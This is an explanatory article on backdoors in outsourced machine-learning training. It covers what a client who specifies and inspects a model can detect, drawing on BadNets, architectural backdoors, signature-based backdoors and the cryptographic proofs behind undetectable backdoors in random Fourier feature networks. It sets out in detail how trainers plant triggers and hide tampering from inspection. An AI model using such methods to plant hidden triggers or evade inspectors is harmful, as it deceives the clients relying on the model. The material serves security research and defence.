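# The open-box scenario in outsourced training: what a client learns by specifying a model and then inspecting it

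## Background: outsourced training, backdoors and two levels of access

In outsourced training, a client orders a machine-learning model and a trainer produces it. The client avoids the cost of computers and specialists, and receives the model as a large file of numbers. A dishonest trainer may give the model a backdoor, a hidden property that lets anyone who holds a secret change the model's output by altering the input.

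*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a bank. The bank wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It hires an outside company called Snoogle to build the classifier, then tests it on held-out data, meaning applications that the bank kept out of training and for which it knows the right answer. The classifier does well, but Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the least significant bits of the requested amount, produces an approval. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, and the bank's accuracy check does not reveal this.

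### What the trainer hands back

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights $w_i$, adds a list of offsets $b_i$, and passes every result through a fixed non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The last layer's numbers give the answer, such as "approve" or "refuse". The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide each one is, and which function $\phi$ they use. The network can't compute anything useful until somebody sets its weights, of which there may be millions or billions.

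Training sets the network's weights. The trainer repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Finding the best possible weights is intractable in general, so practitioners use procedures that work well but are not guaranteed to find them. These procedures normally start from random weights, because otherwise the network tends to get stuck in a poor configuration.

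Because of the random start, two honest runs of the same procedure on the same data end in different weights, so there is no single correct file to compare with the one that arrived. A client who opens the file can only check whether it looks like a plausible draw from the reference distribution, which is the range of models an honest run could have produced, with their probabilities. This is a weaker test than comparing it with a known correct file.

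### What a test on held-out data can show

An accuracy check like the bank's was already the standard assumption when researchers first described this kind of attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) models a user who sends a trainer the description of an architecture, receives weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. The target might come from a service agreement or from a simpler model trained in-house. The trainer may produce the weights in any way, including setting them by hand. In one experiment, a network for recognising American street signs learned to respond to a trigger, the pattern in an input that activates a backdoor. The trigger was an object such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network recognised the trigger reliably, and its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point.

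The check is weak because it can easily miss rare surprises. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 randomly chosen applications through the classifier and sees no surprises. If surprises occur at a true rate $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. So the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" (three divided by the number of cases) to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that seeing no such event does not mean a drug is free of risk.

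A trigger can be far rarer than that. If it consists of 30 particular bits taking particular values, and those bits are otherwise random, it appears by chance in about one in a billion applications. Ten thousand tests would then include it with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. To lower the 95% bound to one in a billion, the bank would need three billion labelled applications. Even if a test did include the trigger, the bank might learn nothing from it, since a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about 300 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 cases and the triggered mistake would look like another of them.

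Even with a larger sample, the bank would only be estimating how often the model fails on applications as they normally come in. Snoogle's customers deliberately write the trigger into theirs. The model could fail on one in a billion ordinary applications and still fail on every application from people who have paid for the secret.

### Why clients outsource, and what they can then see

Clients often lack the expertise to design a model, or know what model they want but lack the computing power to train it. Gu and colleagues noted that training could take weeks on many processors, and that two days before a major conference deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors rose to $144 an hour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a market that has since become more concentrated, in which a few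 laboratories train the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) that everyone else relies on.

A client's reason for outsourcing training affects what it can check. A company without specialists hands over its data, lets the trainer choose the network and training method, and tests the result on new inputs. It has black-box access, which means it can only submit inputs and read outputs. A company that lacks only computing power can specify the architecture and training procedure itself, then examine every weight in the returned model. It has white-box access and also knows what the trainer was supposed to do. The name "open-box scenario" for this second arrangement follows the heading "The Open Box" in Quanta Magazine's article on the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (March 2023).

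The open-box scenario requires the client both to specify the model and to see inside it, and a user can do either without the other. The user Gu and colleagues imagined fixed the architecture but looked only at an accuracy figure. Someone who downloads the published weights of a foundation model has full white-box access to a model whose training they never specified. Security researchers also often use "black-box" and "white-box" for what an attacker can see, but here the terms describe what the inspector can see.

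Black-box access still allows much more than a held-out test, because the inspector can choose unusual inputs and use each output to decide what to try next. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker level of access in which the inspector learns only averages, such as the model's expected error on the client's data. A bank that looks only at the accuracy figure has roughly this level of access.

### A formal definition of a backdoor

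Before 2022, researchers mostly called a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detectors of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this with a definition built from three algorithms.

Train, the honest procedure, takes examples drawn from the client's data distribution and returns a classifier $h$ that labels each input $+1$ or $-1$ (for the bank, approve or refuse).

Backdoor, the dishonest procedure, also takes examples and returns a classifier, $\tilde h$, but it returns a backdoor key $bk$ as well, the secret its holder uses to determine how to alter an input.

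Activate uses the key. Given an input $x$, it returns a new input $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The altered input stays within a small distance $\gamma$ of the original, but the decision flips. Under this definition, a backdoor may work on only some inputs, though in the strongest constructions it works on all of them.

To make the backdoor hard to find, Goldwasser and colleagues separately require that the models Backdoor returns be indistinguishable from those Train returns. A backdoor is therefore undetectable only relative to some honest procedure and some level of access. The question of whether the weights fit the honest procedure has a definite meaning only if the client has specified that procedure, as the client does with Train in the open-box scenario.

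The condition applies only to the finished model. Backdoor may corrupt the data, ignore the prescribed steps or tamper with the random numbers, as long as nobody can tell from the model. If Train yields accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, so inputs carrying the trigger must be vanishingly rare in the client's ordinary data. Good accuracy on held-out data is therefore hardly evidence against an undetectable backdoor, since a model with one would be accurate too.

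Bogdanov and colleagues keep the three algorithms but use the key differently. Their Activate algorithm turns an input into a different one that the backdoored model maps to almost the same output. An honest model would normally give the two clearly different outputs. The key holder can therefore get a changed input past a system that should detect the change.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

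Honestly trained classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers have found such inputs for many kinds of classifier. A backdoor might therefore seem to add little to a model that anyone can already fool.

Gu and colleagues answer that adversarial examples are "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a trainer deliberately inserts a backdoor and chooses what triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone with enough skill may find and exploit an adversarial example, while making a backdoored input requires the key. Their backdoors also need smaller changes to the input. For geometrical reasons, a random input with $d$ coordinates very likely lies within a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from a point where the classifier changes its answer, but their backdoors need a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$,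 for a small $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, these distances are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

Ordering a training method that removes adversarial examples does not protect a client from backdoors either. Suppose that none of the method's honestly trained classifiers had adversarial examples, and that a trainer had an undetectable backdoor for the method. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example close by. A fast program that certified whether a classifier is robust would accept the honest classifiers and reject the backdoored ones. This would contradict the assumption that no fast test can tell them apart, so no such program can exist for that training method. The argument applies only where someone has proved that an undetectable backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this at the white-box level for certain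 networks with a random first layer, where the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

### Two meanings of "undetectable"

The indistinguishability in their definition is computational. Take any test $A$ that looks at a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest", and that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter $n$. Compare how often it answers 1 on models from each source:

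$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$$

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every such test, this gap is negligible, meaning that as $n$ grows it eventually falls below the inverse of any polynomial in $n$, even $1/n^{100}$. The test may only query the model at the black-box level, while at the white-box level it also receives all the weights.

Proofs of this kind, like modern encryption, depend on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve it, the guarantee would no longer hold. The definition also describes how the difficulty of detecting a backdoor grows with size, so by itself it doesn't give a figure for how hard detection is in a network of a particular size.

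Statistical undetectability drops the limit on computing time. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, a number from 0 to 1. For distributions with densities $\rho_0$ (honest models) and $\rho_1$ (backdoored models) it is

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac12 \int |\rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x)|\,dx,$$

and this equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes.

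It translates directly into what an inspector can achieve. Say that a coin toss decides whether the client receives an honest or a backdoored model, and let $E$ be the set of models that the inspector's test calls backdoored. The test is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 \Pr\nolimits_1(E) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \Pr\nolimits_0(E)\bigr) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + \Pr\nolimits_1(E) - \Pr\nolimits_0(E)\bigr) \le \tfrac12(1 + d_{TV}).$$

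The best test reaches the bound by letting $E$ contain exactly the models that are more likely under backdoored training. The bound is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) restates for guesses from a single sample. At a distance of 0.1, no inspector can be right more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

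The same inequality applies to real clients, who do not face even odds. Whatever share of trainers is dishonest, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the distance. If the distance is 0.1, an inspector who wrongly accuses 5% of honest trainers will catch at most 15% of dishonest ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, weights included, shrinks to zero as the networks grow. This definition is stronger than the computational one in that it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing time, but it is looser in that the distance can shrink slowly. In their own construction, a fast test can tell the two kinds of model apart with an advantage that is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

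Unlimited computing power would not expose a backdoor in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study. An inspector could find a working key by trying every possible one, but the same search would nearly always find a working key in an honestly trained network too, so finding one would not show that the trainer had cheated.

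## What specifying and opening a model rules out

The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study are an extreme case, because the trainer returns a model that meets the client's specification in every respect. Most known backdoors are cruder. Some add a part the client didn't ask for, and others leave weights that ordinary training would almost never produce. A client who specified the model and can inspect it has a fair chance of noticing either.

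### The argument for the open-box scenario

The argument has three steps. A client who specified the architecture can compare the delivered network with it, and anything the trainer added will appear as a difference. If the client also specified the training procedure, a trainer who tampers must still return weights that look like a draw from the reference distribution. Someone can also rerun the procedure and compare the results.

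Comparing architectures is exact and takes little computation. If the client ordered five layers of given widths with a given function $\phi$ between them, a short program can check the delivered file against that order. The client can also skip the comparison by accepting only parameter values from the trainer and loading them into its own code, so that the trainer cannot add an extra component.

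Comparing weights is harder, because the client knows how the weights should be produced but usually not what distribution they should follow. Some weights keep their random starting values, and the client knows the distribution of these. If a million of them are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average will lie within 0.003 of zero in about 99.7% of honest models. Nobody has a formula like this for the weights that training adjusts in a deep network. An inspector has to learn what those weights normally look like from honestly trained examples, and each example costs as much to train as the client's own model, which the client couldn't afford to train.

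The inspector also needs more than a few honest examples. Suppose the inspector chooses one measurement in advance and rejects a delivered model if it scores higher than all of $N$ honest examples. An honest delivery will score highest with probability $1/(N+1)$, so holding false accusations to 5% takes 19 honest training runs. Smaller networks take less compute to train, but then the inspector has to assume that large ones behave in the same way.

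Rerunning the procedure takes a lot of resources for the same reason, and an exact comparison also requires a record of the random numbers the trainer drew. But a client who doesn't know the procedure can't rerun it at all.

### An added component: the signature-based backdoor

The most general backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe works on any classifier, however the trainer made it. It uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update really comes from its maker. The signer generates two keys. The secret signing key turns any message into a matching string of bits, the signature. The public verification key lets anyone check whether a signature matches a message, but doesn't help them produce one. Even someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice cannot feasibly sign a new message. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.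 These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and practically all cryptography depends on them.

To build the backdoor, the trainer takes a finished classifier $h$ and adds a verifier that runs beside it. The verifier treats one part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $\sigma$. With $vk$ for the verification key, the combined model is

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \sigma) \text{ accepts} \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

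where $y$ is the answer that the key holder wants and has written into the message. The signing key serves as the backdoor key. In the bank's case, most of the application would be the message, and the signature would sit in details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the amounts. If a signature has $n$ bits, the altered application differs from the original in at most $n+1$ bits.

No feasible black-box test can find this backdoor. The models $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same output on every input that lacks a valid signature. To find an input on which they differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. This holds however the tester chooses its queries, so it also applies to testing methods that nobody has invented yet.

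White-box access can expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that replaces the signature with a checksum, a fixed arithmetic condition on the input. They say that anyone can discover this version "by looking at the network structure". The signature version has the same layout, and they don't try to hide the verifier from anyone who can open the model. Michael Kim, one of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the added part might be a bit of Python code with an instruction to do something different when the trigger is present.

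Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the idea for image classifiers. Their model consists of an ordinary network, a decoder that extracts a message and a signature from the pixels, a verification circuit, and a switch that selects which output the user receives. The user gives the trainer the data and specific training configurations, but then checks only the model's accuracy on held-out images. The open-box scenario also requires the user to inspect the model, and reading the list of components would have exposed the verification circuit.

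The client has to check the width of the layers and the connections between them, as well as the number of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes have verifiers that fit into four layers, so a trainer can add such a verifier to a network with four or more layers without making it deeper. The network still gets wider, because the verifier needs its own units.

Finding the verifier does not give the bank the backdoor key, because the delivered file contains the verification key and Snoogle keeps the signing key. An inspector can read exactly what the verifier accepts and still be unable to write an application that it would accept. Snoogle's customers also cannot use the altered applications they have bought to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

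The bank doesn't need the signing key, though. It can run the verifier over its old applications to find every one that carried a valid signature. It can also delete the verifier and keep $h$, which gives the same answers on all inputs without a valid signature. So in its plain form, this backdoor is one of the easiest to remove once somebody opens the model, even though no black-box test can detect it.

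A trainer could try to make the verifier unreadable through obfuscation, a family of cryptographic methods for rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, studies backdoors in obfuscated models. Or Zamir, another of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that obfuscated code might still look suspicious but would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. That excuse is much weaker if the client ordered an ordinary network of a stated shape, because an obfuscated program is plainly something else.

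A more serious difficulty is that networks often have more capacity than their task needs. In principle, a trainer could use some of the weights in the specified layers to imitate a verifier, and the architecture would still match the order. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature verifiers that resemble naturally trained networks, but they could not prove that an inspector with white-box access would miss them. Weights that perform exact bit operations seem likely to stand out from weights that training has adjusted in small steps. Comparing architectures cannot settle whether they do, because that depends on the reference distribution.

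### Backdoors in the architecture itself

A trainer, or anyone else who publishes model designs, can also put the backdoor in the architecture instead of the weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) did this with image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They added a connection from the input image to a layer late in the network and placed a detector on that connection, built from standard operations with no trainable weights. The detector contributes almost nothing when the image is ordinary, but when a small checkerboard appears in the corner, it sends large values into the later layers and ruins the classification.

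They compared this with two backdoors stored in the weights. One was made with the BadNets method of Gu and colleagues, which alters the training data, and the other by editing a finished network's weights by hand. The accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. For each attack, they trained 50 models and kept the most effective one whose accuracy on clean images was at least 75%, as a real attacker could.

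| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | none |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | gone |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% | gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | still works |

The last column matters most. In the retraining test, the user discarded all the delivered weights, started again from random ones and trained the network honestly on a different task, recognising faces. The two backdoors in the weights disappeared, as expected, but the architectural one still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight when the trigger was present. In the published examples, the network identified everyone as Will Smith. A milder test, in which a user continued training a German road-sign classifier on Belgian signs, gave similar results. The hand-edited backdoor was gone after one pass and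 the BadNets one faded slowly, while the architectural one remained.

This is a problem for two of the three steps in the argument. Running the procedure again doesn't help if the procedure includes the bad design, since even someone who follows it honestly will build the backdoor. Comparing the weights with the reference distribution doesn't help because every model in that distribution has the backdoor, so the delivered weights fit it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, likens them to a malicious gate in an integrated circuit that stays dormant until triggered.

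Only the architecture check is left, and it works well for a client who wrote the architecture. The client can find the additional connection by comparing the delivered network with their design, and can reject the model without working out what the connection does. If the client instead copied a design from a public repository and that design contains the backdoor, the delivered network will match it. The client then has to judge whether the design itself is suspicious, which is far harder than checking whether two designs are the same.

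The trigger detector that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built has to receive the original image directly, because nobody can predict how the trigger will look after passing through several trained layers. A cautious client can therefore reject designs that connect the input straight to a late layer. Their version that forces the network to choose one particular category needs an unusual output layer, which they say is much easier to spot. But they warn that some modern designs come from automated searches and are already so irregular that an odd connection would be hard to see.

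Reading through the code may not help much either. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, cite earlier studies that found architectural backdoors hard to detect even in fairly simple networks. They add that detection is harder in models that handle both images and text, because these combine many modules. A client with its own design to compare against should therefore prefer a mechanical comparison to a careful reading of the code.

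The comparison must also include the operations inside the layers. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates a backdoor in the function $\phi$ that leaves the weights identical to those of a clean model. Checking the layer sizes and weights would not reveal it. Loading the delivered weights into the client's own code removes this backdoor, because the client's version of $\phi$ replaces the trainer's. This protection is only as trustworthy as the client's code, much of which will come from software libraries that the client did not write.

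### BadNets: a backdoor in the weights alone

In the scenario Gu and colleagues study, the client chooses the layers and expects only the weights back. The trainer therefore can't add a separate network to recognise the trigger and override the main one's output, which they point out would be the natural way to build a backdoor. So they asked whether the client's own network could learn both to do its intended task and to respond to the trigger.

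The researchers first tried the attack on handwritten digits, using a standard network with four trained layers that reads 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner. They trained the network on data in which some images had the trigger and a false label. In one set of experiments, the single-pixel trigger was meant to make the network read one particular digit as another, and they tested all 90 combinations of true and false digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. On images with the trigger, the network gave the false answer at least 99.91% of the time.

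A more demanding version made the network label every digit as the next one up when the trigger was present. The network learned to do this with no change to its architecture, even though the task seems to require two sets of answers and a way of switching between them. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, and it gave the false answer on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

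The traffic-sign experiments used a larger network that locates signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. An honestly trained network averaged 90.0% accuracy. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored networks to classify a stop sign as a speed limit when it carried a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. These networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, respectively, and misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with stickers. The researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

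Some of these networks were less well hidden than the averages suggest. The one with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. Another, which gave a random wrong answer whenever it saw a yellow square, averaged 86.4% accuracy on clean images. A client might have been suspicious of these figures if it knew what an honest network could achieve, but one that outsourced the training because it could not do it in-house would have had nothing to compare them with.

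The backdoor also partly survived a change of task. A second user took the American network, kept its early layers and retrained the last three on Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. For a network derived from an American one without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy to 45.1% on images with the trigger and 68.3% on clean images. Retraining a few layers is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the whole procedure.

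All of these networks would pass an architecture comparison because Gu and colleagues didn't change the architecture. Fixing the architecture rules out a second network that detects the trigger, but the specified network can still learn to detect it.

In the digit networks, some first-layer filters (small grids of weights that respond to a local pattern in the image) served only to recognise the trigger. The researchers saw no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but three groups of units in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. This suggests that the weights had features that honest training would not have produced.

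An inspector would not necessarily have found the three groups. Gu and colleagues located them by averaging the network's activity over images with the sticker and over images without it, then comparing the two averages. They could do this because they had chosen the sticker. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has the same weights but can't make that comparison, and must first work out which of the network's many units deserve attention.

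### What the trainer still controls

Even if the client fixes the architecture and procedure and loads the weights into its own code, the trainer still chooses the data, its order, the random numbers, and whether to change the weights after training. The instructions may cover all of these, but the client sees only the finished weights. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the size of the training steps or the number of images per step to make the attack work. A client could have specified both settings, but the finished weights would not have contained a record of the values used.

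Altered data probably leaves the most visible evidence. BadNets used altered data and produced units with no legitimate purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of existing statistical defences as a sign that backdoors planted through the data are unlikely to be undetectable by their strict definition. This expectation is based on experience with particular attacks, not on a theorem, and it doesn't establish how much work detection would take for a client.

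The evidence on edits after training is more mixed. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin changed the weights of finished networks by hand and claimed that this introduced no artifacts. Goldwasser and colleagues object that the only support for this claim is that the edits evaded the defences available at the time, with no definition of an artifact and no proof. They still think it plausible that some of these edits would meet their own definition of undetectability. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the hand-edited network lost more than four percentage points of accuracy on clean images, although another editor might lose less. An edit can be detectable in the finished weights if it moves them outside what training normally produces, and a skilled trainer will try to avoid that.

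A trainer can also plant a backdoor through the order of the data, while following the client's instructions about the data exactly. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite earlier work by Shumailov and others in which an attacker did this with unaltered data. If the procedure calls for a random order, an honest run could have produced the same order, and therefore the same weights, by chance. Inspection therefore could not prove that the trainer cheated. At best, an inspector could find that the weights have some feature that random orders very rarely produce. If the client prescribes the exact order, the trainer can no longer attribute a different order to chance. But the client still cannot read the order directly from the weights, and checking it means repeating at least part of the training.

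Deviations in the random draws are the hardest to detect by inspection. A trainer can use the right architecture and data, carry out every prescribed step, and still draw the starting weights from a distribution that only looks like the specified one. For some networks, white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues show that no inspector can reliably detect this from the finished weights.

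## Proofs about networks with one random layer

A client has the best chance of detecting tampering in weights that keep their random starting values, because the client knows which distribution they should follow. Some networks have a whole layer of such weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can still hide a backdoor in that layer. No feasible test will find it unless someone discovers a fast way to solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

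### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features in 2007 to speed up kernel methods. A kernel method classifies an input by how similar it is to each training example, which is slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced these comparisons with a layer of randomly chosen functions and trained a simple classifier on the layer's outputs.

In random Fourier features, the random functions are cosines. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, a network with $m$ cosines computes

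$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Each cosine is a wave across the space of inputs. The list $g_i$ sets the wave's direction and the spacing of its crests, and $b_i$ shifts the wave along that direction. The function sgn returns $+1$ for a positive sum and $-1$ for a negative one.

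The honest procedure draws every coordinate of $g_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, draws $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and never changes either. It trains only the output weights $w_i$, using any method for fitting a linear classifier.

This looks like a good network for a client to order. If the bank's applications have 1,000 coordinates and the network has 5,000 cosines, the bank knows the exact distribution of the five million first-layer weights, and only the 5,000 output weights depend on the data.

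### What the theorem covers

The dishonest trainer in the theorem uses the client's architecture, data and algorithm, and fits the output weights honestly. Only the lists $g_i$ come from a different distribution. The resulting network has a backdoor key $bk$, a list of $d$ numbers that reverses the classifier's answer when added to an input. The backdoor is computationally undetectable, even to an inspector who sees every weight and all the training data.

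The theorem holds for any data and any efficient way of fitting the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. Its one technical condition is that the weighted sum inside sgn must not come too close to zero on valid inputs. If only some inputs meet the condition, the proof guarantees the backdoor only for those. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the others are so near the classifier's boundary that ordinary techniques for finding adversarial examples could change their classification.

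A client learns nothing new by asking the trainer to reveal its random draws, because these are the first-layer weights and offsets, which the client already has. A trainer who chose the draws dishonestly but did the rest of the computation correctly could still supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, unless the proof also covered where the draws came from.

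Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented this construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* and found no detectable difference from clean models in their tests.

### How the key reverses every cosine

A cosine repeats every $2\pi$, and half a period later it has the opposite value. The tampered lists $g_i$ all share one property: the inner product of $g_i$ with the key is very close to a whole number plus one half. Write $\theta_i$ for the angle inside the $i$-th cosine before the alteration, and $k_i$ for the whole number. After the key holder adds $bk$ to the input, the cosine becomes

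$$\cos\bigl(\theta_i + 2\pi(k_i + \tfrac12)\bigr) = \cos(\theta_i + \pi) = -\cos\theta_i.$$

The whole number can differ from one cosine to the next, because adding full periods doesn't change a cosine. Every term in the weighted sum changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The trainer can therefore train those weights honestly. In practice the inner products are only approximately a whole number plus a half, but these small errors don't matter because the sum is required to stay away from zero.

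An honestly trained network would almost never have such a key. For any fixed list of the same length as $bk$, the inner products would have fractional parts spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that 100 of them all fall within 0.01 of one half is $0.02^{100}$, or about one in $10^{170}$. Anyone who holds the key can therefore prove that the trainer tampered with the network. With enough cosines, an inspector with unlimited computing time could also find the key by trying every direction, so this backdoor is undetectable computationally but not statistically.

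The key holder adds the same list to every input. An observer who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract the original from the altered version to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable" for this reason. Any customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service could start a competing service, which the signature-based backdoor would not allow. The bank could also learn the key from a single customer who submitted both versions, and then check it against the first layer.

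### Clouds with hidden stripes

Each list $g_i$ can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. In an honest first layer, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle and equally spread in every direction. In a tampered layer, the cloud is divided into thin, evenly spaced slabs along a secret direction. An observer has to know that direction to see the slabs.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell such clouds from round ones in *Continuous LWE* (2020). They started from learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The task in LWE is to find a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by some number $q$. Without the errors, the elimination method taught in school would solve the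 equations quickly.

Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) uses ordinary real numbers instead. Each sample consists of a random point $y$ from a round Gaussian cloud in $n$ dimensions and a number

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is the secret direction and $e$ is a small random error of typical size $\beta$. The notation "mod 1" means that only the part after the decimal point remains. The task is to tell these samples from ones in which $z$ is purely random. The points whose $z$ lies near one fixed value form a striped cloud, and Bruna and colleagues proved that recognising the stripes is as hard as the original task. There are about $\gamma$ stripes per unit of length, each about $\beta/\gamma$ thick. The backdoor uses the value one half, which puts the stripes where a shift by the key reverses the cosines.

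### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

The proof shows that a fast program that recognises backdoored cosine networks from their weights could also recognise stripes in a cloud of points. Someone with such a cloud could use the points as the first layer of a network, carry out the rest of the training as specified and run the program on the result. The network is an exact draw from the reference distribution if the cloud is round, and from the dishonest trainer's distribution if the cloud has stripes. The program would therefore recognise stripes exactly as well as it recognises backdoors.

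That program would also solve problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the corners of a grid. Finding the shortest step between lattice points is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it, even approximately, in hundreds of dimensions when the given vectors are long and nearly parallel. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such problems. Their proof requires at least $2\sqrt n$ stripes per unit of length and a ratio $\gamma/\beta$ that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

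Their proof turns an unknown lattice point into a secret direction. Take a target $t$ that lies near the lattice, so that $t = u + v$, where $u$ is the nearest lattice point and $v$ is a short, unknown offset. Every lattice has a dual lattice, whose points have whole-number inner products with all points of the first. For a point $y$ of the dual lattice, $\langle y, u\rangle$ is therefore a whole number and vanishes mod 1:

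$$\langle y, t\rangle = \langle y, u\rangle + \langle y, v\rangle \equiv \langle y, v\rangle \pmod 1.$$

With some noise added, $y$ and this remainder form a CLWE sample whose secret is $v$. A solver that finds $v$ has found the nearest lattice point. A quantum step then uses the solver to produce shorter lattice vectors than before, and the process repeats until they are short enough. Each round loses a factor of about $\sqrt n$, and the required number of stripes offsets this loss.

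A detector that succeeded only on randomly generated networks would still solve lattice problems for every lattice, including the hardest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need to assume only that at least one of two such problems has no fast quantum algorithm. The first is to estimate the length of the shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, and the second is to find a full set of short independent vectors. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later connected CLWE directly to ordinary LWE, through a reduction that Collins and colleagues describe as simpler. They note that it also holds under assumptions about classical computers alone.

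A small key weakens the guarantee in practice. If the key alters only some coordinates of the input, the stripes involve only those coordinates. In the earlier example of 10,000 coordinates with $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the key alters about ten. The inspector then has to find those ten coordinates and a direction in ten dimensions. The theorem gives no estimate of how much work that takes.

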